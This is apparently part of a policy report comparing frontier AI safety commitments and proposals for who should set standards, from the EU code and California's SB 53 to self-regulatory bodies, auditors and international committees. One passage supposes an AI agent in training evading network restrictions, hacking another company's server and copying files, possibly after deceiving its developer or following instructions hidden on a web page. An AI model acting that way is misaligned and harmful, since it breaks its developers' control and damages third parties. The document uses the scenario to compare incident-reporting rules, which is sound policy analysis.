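| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce how it will introduce controls, including checks that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for these controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of its board review compliance |

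The auditors are therefore due a month before the minimum standards. Until the standards are ready, an auditor may be able to compare a company's controls only with the company's own plans. The White House statement also refers to "internal" standards, which could differ between companies.

In November six governments and ten companies supported a broader pledge, the Paris call for AI safety and security. The governments were Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and the companies included Anthropic, Cohere, Mistral and OpenAI. According to the Canadian news site BetaKit, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing, give early warnings of danger and shut down systems that go wrong. The signatories also promised to develop and follow common technical standards.

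The United States, China, Google and Meta had not signed, although the call remains open. The UK and Australia were not among the first six governments to sign. The signatories have not made clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

### Where the texts agree and conflict

Most of these texts set out the same few measures: a written plan for managing severe risks, tests before release, some outside scrutiny and incident reports. They differ in who wrote them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

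| Text or body | Who writes it | Status in early December 2026 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | EU legislators; independent chairs wrote the code | Commission can enforce the Act; signing the code is voluntary | Up to €15 million or 3% of global turnover, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act |
| California's SB 53 | State legislature; developers write their frameworks | In force | Up to $1 million per violation |
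| Australian AI Standards | Government | Announced, no bill yet | "Significant", amount unknown |
| UK best practice | AI Security Institute, with developers | First statement in October 2026 | None |
| US incident practices | CAISSI and two security agencies | Published in October 2026 | None |
| International network's guidance | Ten members' institutes | First document in July 2026 | None |
| INCITS 594202x | Committee open to interested parties | In development | None by itself |
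| Frontier Model Forum reports | Industry association | Published | None |
| Appia specifications | Foundation that OpenAI helped to create | Planned | None by themselves |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Reported plan | Undecided |
| White House accord | US administration and six companies | Signed, first deadlines on 31 December | None |
| Paris call | Six governments and ten companies | Open to more signatories | None |

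The shared vocabulary hides some large differences. Suppose an AI agent in training gets around its network restrictions, breaks into another company's server and copies some files, but nobody is hurt.

- Under the American incident practices this is a control incident, and the developer should notify the government.
- Under the EU code it probably counts as a serious cybersecurity breach, and a company that has signed has five days to make a first report.
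- California's law requires a report only in narrower cases. With no death or injury, the incident would probably count only if the agent had deceived its developer to escape control, in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.
- Australia has yet to define an incident or decide how quickly companies must report one.

Whether the American practices treat a hack as a control incident also depends on why the agent did it. If the agent followed instructions that a criminal had hidden on a web page, the hack would not count, because the practices count an attacker's instructions as instructions, even though the hacked company would suffer the same harm.

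Outside scrutiny varies just as much. The EU code normally requires independent tests of the model itself. The White House accord calls for an auditor hired by the company, whose findings may never be made public. The British institute is independent of the developers but relies on them for access to their models.

The texts also cover different models. A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is above the EU's threshold but below California's. The World Internet Conference's report defines frontier AI by capability and uses no fixed threshold.

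A developer can handle most of these differences by following the strictest text on each point. This doesn't work when one government objects to what another wants, as when the White House reportedly asked companies to withhold models from British testers. A developer would then have to break its agreement with one government or refuse the other's request.

The penalties are also very unequal. For a developer with a global turnover of $20 billion, the maximum EU fine is $600 million, while California can seek $1 million for each violation. The EU can also take a model off its market, which could cost a company far more than either fine.

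Regulators of other industries can also put pressure on AI developers. The European Central Bank gave the largest eurozone banks until 31 October to show how they would defend themselves against AI-driven attacks, PYMNTS reported. This requirement applies to banks rather than developers, but banks may respond by demanding more evidence of safety from their suppliers.

Laws can also give voluntary texts legal force. The AI Act requires developers to test their most powerful models with state-of-the-art methods, and the Forum's reports could help define which methods qualify. California's law requires a large developer to describe how it incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice into its safety framework. If the developer promises in that framework to follow the INCITS standard and then doesn't, the state can seek a penalty. But the law doesn't require it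 to adopt any particular standard, so a developer can reduce this risk by promising less.

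## Who should define safety standards for frontier AI?

In July 2026 the heads of three leading AI companies each wanted a different overseer for frontier models, and Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared each proposal with an existing institution. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency that could block a model's release, as the Federal Aviation Administration can ground an unsafe aircraft. Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, wanted an industry-funded body like FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory organisation. Sam Altman of OpenAI wanted a US-led international forum like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Others favour formal standards bodies, independent chairs or private auditors.

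The experience of other industries suggests five tests for these proposals:

- **Knowledge:** Can the people who write the standard find out how the models work and how they fail?
- **Independence:** Do they rely on the companies they measure for money, jobs or information?
- **Voice:** Can people who would suffer from an accident influence the text?
- **Speed:** How soon can the drafters correct a rule that is wrong or out of date?
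- **Consequences:** What does a company lose by breaking the standard?

Doing well on all five is hard because most experts on frontier models work or used to work for the developers, and consulting the public takes time.

### A self-regulatory organisation

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis proposed that the United States set up a federally supervised standards body, funded mostly by industry. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would choose a set of benchmarks and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. At first, developers would submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the body's assessment had proved reliable, frontier models from any country would have to pass it before release in the United States.

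This proposal does well on knowledge and speed. Testing frontier models takes a lot of computing power and experts whom AI companies pay very well, and Hassabis thinks industry funding could cover both. He suggested updating the tests about every three months. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret so developers couldn't train their models to pass them. According to *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026), even David Sacks, a former Trump adviser who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred the idea to direct government regulation.

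Self-regulation has worked in some American industries, but with legal backing. Brokers must belong to FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, so they can't leave to avoid its rules. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, takes public comments on FINRA's rules before approving them and can overturn its penalties. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the SEC had reviewed the decision, finding that a private body probably can't use such a power without government supervision.

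The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) has less legal power. American electricity companies founded it in December 1979, nine months after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Its inspectors, some of them borrowed from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. They don't publish the grades, but the industry's chief executives learn them. Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) found that executives badly wanted to avoid embarrassment in front of their peers. They also had money at stake, because the industry's insurer takes the grades into account and, under federal law, every operator may have to contribute to the damages if any plant has a very costly accident.

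Peer pressure was not always enough. INPO had criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then took its complaints to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left.

| | FINRA | INPO | Hassabis's proposal | The companies' reported plan |
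|---|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Compulsory for most brokers | Voluntary, but every US nuclear operator belongs | Voluntary testing, later a condition of release in the US | No legal duty to join |
| Public supervision | SEC approves rules and reviews penalties | A separate regulator licenses the plants | Federal oversight | None |
| Consequences | Fines, expulsion | Bad grades, insurance costs, peer pressure | Eventually, no access to the US market | Not announced |

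The body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly plan would therefore lack what gave both precedents their force. Stan reports that it would have no government oversight. According to Scripps News' *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against a FINRA-style body. Without a law requiring membership, Meta could stay out.

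AI companies also have weaker reasons to police each other than nuclear operators did. Most electricity companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by helping each other. AI developers compete for the same customers and have no joint liability for accidents. They all want to avoid a disaster that would turn the public against them, but each may hope the others will take the precautions.

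Even with a public supervisor, a self-regulator may be too lenient. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply fully, Kahn reports. FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms as "restricted" but labelled none in the first year. SLCG Economic Consulting thought at least 13 deserved the label, although it advises law firms that work on securities cases and may be inclined to see misconduct. An AI body would probably find it harder to be strict, because a body with three founders could hardly expel Google, while FINRA could lose one of its more than 3,000 member firms with little effect.

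Kahn quotes Yoshua Bengio, who helped write the EU's code of practice, as saying that he understood the pragmatic case for starting with voluntary tests. But Bengio wanted a precise timetable for making them compulsory, and independent audits of whether companies met the standards. Hassabis said only that compulsory tests "could quickly follow" once the method worked, and didn't say who would decide whether it had worked.

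### Would competition law allow it?

The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, was giving a personal opinion when he warned that the leading companies might use new rules to keep out competitors. He was responding to Amodei's request for an exemption from competition law to coordinate a slowdown, not to the planned standards body. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the three companies needed no exemption to talk about safety.

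*Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (Hovenkamp, 2026) explains that American courts usually approve reasonable standards, even when competitors write them, but are unlikely to accept a bare agreement between competitors to hold back innovation. The companies could therefore probably agree that every model must pass a certain test, but not that nobody will train a larger one for six months. Hassabis wanted the body he proposed to be able to coordinate a slowdown if necessary, and that part of his plan would probably need a law.

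Competitors can also misuse a real standards body. Makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring wanted to keep plastic pipes out of an American fire safety code. They filled a 1980 meeting with new members who had instructions to vote against plastic, and the proposal to allow it lost by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that competition law applied to their actions.

A frontier AI standard could similarly exclude competitors. It might require developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model, which is impossible once anyone can download it. Such a rule could have a good safety reason and also remove a cheaper rival. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety and objects to their writing the rules among themselves. Hassabis's board would give open-source developers a say,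 and his rules would exempt start-ups whose models are not at the frontier. He reserved no seats for consumers, workers or others whom an accident might harm.

### A government institute

A government institute does not need fees or approval from the companies it tests. Its staff can work with classified information about biological and nuclear weapons, which a private body could not easily get. They can change a test without holding a vote, and they answer to the public through elected politicians. Amodei's proposed agency would have legal power to stop a release, which neither the British nor the American institute has.

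Politicians can also interfere with an institute, as the quick changes of director at the American centre suggest. According to Kahn, the administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Such ties are a reasonable concern, but a government that rejects everyone who has worked for a frontier developer will struggle to find people who understand the models. A power to block releases would make political interference more serious, because a government could use it against a company it disliked.

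Supporters can answer that a law could protect the institute by giving the director a fixed term, guaranteeing access to models and requiring the staff to publish their results. A company could appeal to a court if the agency blocked its model. These protections would help with independence and consequences, but Congress would have to pass them, and the Trump administration has repeatedly said it doesn't want to license AI.

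A regulator with legal power may also lack technical knowledge. The FAA can ground any American airliner, but it lets manufacturers' employees do much of the certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software pushed their noses down. Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had misled the FAA about the software. An AI agency that relied on developers to explain their own models could be misled too, so it would need enough computing power and skilled staff to run its own tests.

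### Formal standards bodies

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue for voluntary standards that private organisations write by consensus. They say no real institution can match the ideal of a regulator that is democratic, expert, quick and able to enforce its rules cheaply. Democratic procedures take time, for example, and detailed rules go out of date sooner. They therefore think policymakers should compare standards bodies with alternatives that exist. Mueller and Yoo mostly compare them with traditional regulation, such as the EU's AI Act.

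Mueller and Yoo think standards bodies would do better, partly because engineers who work on the technology can take part in the drafting. Several bodies can also try different standards, so that companies learn which work best. They add that standards can spread across borders without a treaty, and they point to the internet, mobile networks, cybersecurity and encryption as fields where standards became the main way of setting rules.

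Their examples are more convincing for compatibility standards than for safety standards, which companies have less reason of their own to follow. If several safety standards compete, a developer can also choose the one that is easiest to meet.

Encryption is a better comparison, because it protects people from attack. In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology invited cryptographers around the world to propose a new standard. They submitted 15 designs and spent years trying to break each other's, and the institute adopted the winner in 2001. The process drew heavily on outside knowledge, but a government institute ran it. Cryptographers could also show that a rival design was weak by breaking it. AI researchers can break a model's safeguards too, but they have no comparable method for showing that a model will remain under control.

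The claim that standards are faster to produce than legislation is also doubtful. The EU's standard on AI quality management took about 41 months from the Commission's request to legal effect, while the AI Act took just over 39 months from the Commission's proposal to entry into force. This is only one comparison, and the standard had to satisfy the Commission as well as the standards committee. A purely voluntary standard can be faster, but developers have less reason to follow it.

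Mueller and Yoo accept that standards are not binding and that industry may capture the drafting. They argue that better procedures and government support can control both problems. Governments could, for instance, pay for civil society groups to attend or buy only from companies that comply. With enough of this support, private standards could work quite well, but they would no longer be very different from regulation.

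### Independent chairs with a public mandate

The EU's code of practice is the main example of expert working groups setting standards for frontier AI. Its chairs did not need consensus, so no company could delay the draft by refusing to agree. They finished in about ten months. The law behind the code, the EU AI Act, gives companies a reason to sign.

The obvious objection is that a few unelected experts have a lot of influence over the rules for a major industry. They also learn much of what they know from developers, who met the European chairs in separate workshops. A chair who hopes to work for a developer later may be reluctant to offend it.

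Chairs can reduce these problems by publishing each draft, explaining why they rejected comments and declaring their interests. An elected government or its agency can then decide whether to approve the text, which gives it more legitimacy than the chairs could alone. Revision is still difficult because part-time academics return to their universities when they finish. The authority has to bring them back or find replacements whenever new models make the text outdated, and it would probably need permanent staff to collect evidence in the meantime.

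The EU's code also lets each company decide which risks are acceptable. The chairs would have had trouble setting one limit for all of them, because the Act did not specify how much risk the public should accept.

### Licensed private auditors

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose that outside auditors examine frontier developers in depth. The auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice. They would look at the whole company, including its use of unreleased models, because those can also cause harm.

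Not every audit deserves the same confidence, so Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can mainly judge a particular system.
- **AAL-2** requires more access to confidential information. Auditors take less of what the company says on trust and consider risks across the organisation.
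- **AAL-3** would go further in both respects, but isn't yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4** would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company, and is not yet feasible either.

They recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for all frontier AI and AAL-2 soon for the most advanced companies. Auditors would get more access at higher levels. This could include a model's inner workings, training processes, records of the company's computing use, internal safety decisions and interviews with staff.

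Suppose a company claims that its model won't help anyone grow a dangerous virus. At a low level of assurance, auditors might test a copy of the model and read the company's own test results. With more access, they could also interview the people who ran the tests and look for unfavourable results the company had left out. To rule out deception, they would need to know that the copy they tested matched the model the company was running. Some of this information is sensitive, so a few auditors might read it on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement.

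The scheme does well on knowledge if companies grant this access. It is also fairly quick, because Brundage and colleagues want auditors to monitor systems continuously and withdraw a finding when something important changes. But auditors need criteria, because a company could follow a weak safety policy perfectly and still be dangerous. Brundage and colleagues would let auditors choose their own measurements. They want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that would set standards for the audits, with final approval by the government, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It is modelled on the board that has supervised American company auditors since 2002, after accounting scandals at Enron and elsewhere. Supervising auditors would make their measurements more trustworthy, but somebody would still have to decide how safe a model needs to be.

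The main threat to auditors' independence is that the companies they audit pay them. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing its accounts and $27 million for other services. Anyone at Andersen who challenged the accounts would have put both fees at risk. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties and wait before moving to or from an AI company. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

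An experiment in India suggests that how auditors are paid can greatly affect the accuracy of their reports. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 factories in Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid the auditor who measured its pollution. For a randomly selected half, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people recheck some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid these auditors more for accurate reports. The auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories they audited polluted less.

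The same reforms might work for AI, but the White House accord does the opposite by letting each company hire its own auditor. However, the experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much central payment alone would achieve. It also depended on someone being able to measure the same chimney again. A second team could repeat many tests of an AI model, but it couldn't check a judgement about the chance of catastrophe that way.

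Some contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* work for METR and Apollo Research, which test AI models and might get more work under the proposal. This is another reason for someone else to set the criteria, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

### An international committee of regulators

Twenty-one countries and the EU called for international oversight of frontier AI on 22 September 2026, Stan reports. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, hopes leaders will ratify a global agreement at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027, according to the Associated Press' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles to head off*. A committee of national regulators could work out the details, as the Basel Committee does for banks.

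Common international rules would stop a developer from moving to the most lenient country, and small countries could use tests they couldn't afford to develop. They might also get a say in the rules for foreign models their citizens use. Earlier agreements worked best when governments had a shared interest and could see whether others were complying.

| Case | Shared interest | Visible compliance | Result |
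|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph rules, 1865 | Strong, since messages had to cross borders | Yes, because a message either arrived or did not | Delegates from 20 countries agreed |
| Bank capital, 1988 | Fairly strong, since regulators wanted safer banks without putting their own at a disadvantage | Partly, from banks' accounts | Many countries outside the Basel Committee also adopted the rules |
| Cooperation between securities regulators, from 2002 | Fairly strong, since fraud crosses borders | Mostly, because a regulator either answered a request or did not | 101 of 104 regulators signed by the end of 2015 |
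| Nuclear inspections before 1991 | Fairly strong fear of more nuclear-armed states | Good for declared sites, poor for hidden ones | Inspectors missed Iraq's secret weapons programme |
| Growth drugs in meat | Weak, since exporters gained and some importers objected | Yes, because laboratories can measure residues | Votes were close, and the EU kept its ban |

Visible compliance was not enough to prevent the dispute over meat, nor was a shared fear enough to stop Iraq's secret programme. Frontier AI partly meets both conditions. No government wants AI to help terrorists cause a pandemic, or an AI agent to attack its hospitals. But the United States and China also see AI as a source of wealth and military strength, and each has reason to fear that strict rules would help the other. They have agreed to hold talks and set up a channel for AI incidents, which is much less than a common standard.

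Other countries can observe part of what a developer does. Anyone can test a public model, and a very large data centre is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity. It is much harder to see which safety tests a company ran, how well it protects its model from theft, or what it does with models it hasn't released. Kahn points out that a ministry of defence could also build a dangerous model without putting it on the market.

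A committee could begin with topics on which interests conflict less, such as how to define incidents and test public models. Each member could enforce the resulting standards under national law, as countries do with bank capital rules. But few countries have a regulator with power over frontier developers, so most members could not enforce the standards yet.

Hassabis suggested that the United States begin alone, with rules that others could build on. American tests might become a world standard if developers had to pass them to reach American customers. Kahn notes that many countries already rely on American decisions about medicines. But ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* questions why Chinese companies would submit to an American body. A Chinese developer that sells mainly at home could ignore the tests. People in other countries would also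 have no vote on them. China has called for a global organisation open to all countries.

### Who measures, who decides and who enforces?

No proposal does well on all five tests. These ratings are rough judgements, and much depends on the details.

| Proposal | Knowledge | Independence | Voice | Speed | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulatory organisation | High | Low without a public supervisor | Low | High | Strong only with a law |
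| Government institute | Depends on access and staff | High from companies, lower from politicians | Indirect, through elections | High | None without a law |
| Formal standards bodies | Fairly high | Low to medium | Open in principle, expensive in practice | Low | Contracts and insurance, unless a law refers to them |
| Independent chairs | Medium | Fairly high | Public comments | Fairly high at first, uncertain for revisions | Depends on the law behind them |
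| Licensed auditors | High with deep access | Depends on who pays | Low | High for findings | Bad report, with further penalties only if others impose them |
| International committee | Depends on national regulators | Fairly high from companies | Through governments | Low | Reputation and national law |

Several bodies could share the work, as they do for drug residues in meat, where scientists estimate a safe daily intake, governments vote on the limit and national authorities inspect the meat. For AI, one body could measure what a model can do, another could decide how much risk is acceptable and a third could enforce that decision.

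To find out whether a model helps untrained people with a dangerous laboratory procedure, testers might recruit 100 people and give half of them the model. If five of the 50 without it succeed and nine of the 50 with it do, the success rate is 8 percentage points higher with the model (18% versus 10%). With so few people, however, the usual 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 5.5 points lower to 21.5 points higher.

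Specialists can design the test, run it and work out the uncertainty, but their results don't settle whether the company may release the model. Suppose a company must add safeguards unless it can show that the rise is below 10 points. This company has to add them, because the true rise could be 21.5 points. If a regulator must instead prove that the model helps at all, the company can release it without safeguards, because the true effect could be zero. The same unclear evidence leads to different outcomes depending on who has to prove their case, and deciding who does is a political choice.

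How much harm to accept in return for a model's benefits is also a political choice, as is who should bear that harm.

In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission openly chose how much risk to accept from reactors. Its goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from other accidents. Engineers could estimate whether a plant met this goal using data on how often pumps and valves fail. Developers have no comparable data on catastrophes caused by AI. A legislature or regulator could set thresholds for things testers can measure, such as how much a model helps novices or how long its safeguards resist skilled attackers, but it would have to accept that the link between these measurements and the chance of a catastrophe is uncertain.

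Measurement always involves political choices, because testers decide which dangers to look for, how hard to push the model and when to stop. In 1983 a committee of the US National Research Council recommended in *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it. But it advised against giving the two tasks to separate organisations, partly because assessors need to know which questions the decision-makers have to answer. Separate AI bodies for the two tasks would need to stay in close contact for the same reason. Testers could also publish their assumptions and show how different ones would change the result.

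A better argument for keeping enforcement separate is that an AI developer might tell a testing institute about a near miss if the institute couldn't fine it. Since 1976 American pilots have been able to report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, which runs a reporting system for the FAA. The FAA normally doesn't penalise a pilot who promptly reports an accidental violation. Pilots would probably report much less if their reports went straight to the people who could punish them. Deliberate violations by AI developers would need different treatment, since a company could otherwise avoid punishment by confessing.

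Dividing the work also creates risks. An institute may find a dangerous capability but have to wait months for a regulator to act, and each body can blame the others after an accident. A law could reduce these risks by setting deadlines and naming who may stop a release in an emergency.

Several of the proposals divide some of the work among different bodies. Hassabis wanted federal agencies to help test for threats to national security, and outside auditors to help with assessments. But a model would eventually have to pass an assessment by the body he proposed, and he did not say that anyone else would set the pass mark. If the body's board set it, a group largely funded by developers would decide how much risk everyone else should accept. A public supervisor could approve the pass mark, as the SEC approves FINRA's rules, but elected politicians would need to tell it what level of risk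 is acceptable.

In December 2026, while launching principles for AI at Buckingham Palace, Hassabis himself said that deep questions about its impact "cannot be left to technologists alone", according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). But Mike Johnson, the speaker of the US House of Representatives, told CNN that Congress was "obviously less qualified" than the people building frontier models to understand the details, Scripps News reports. He wanted the companies to work out standards with the government. He is probably right that developers know more about how to test a model, but deciding how much risk the public should accept doesn't require knowing how to build one.
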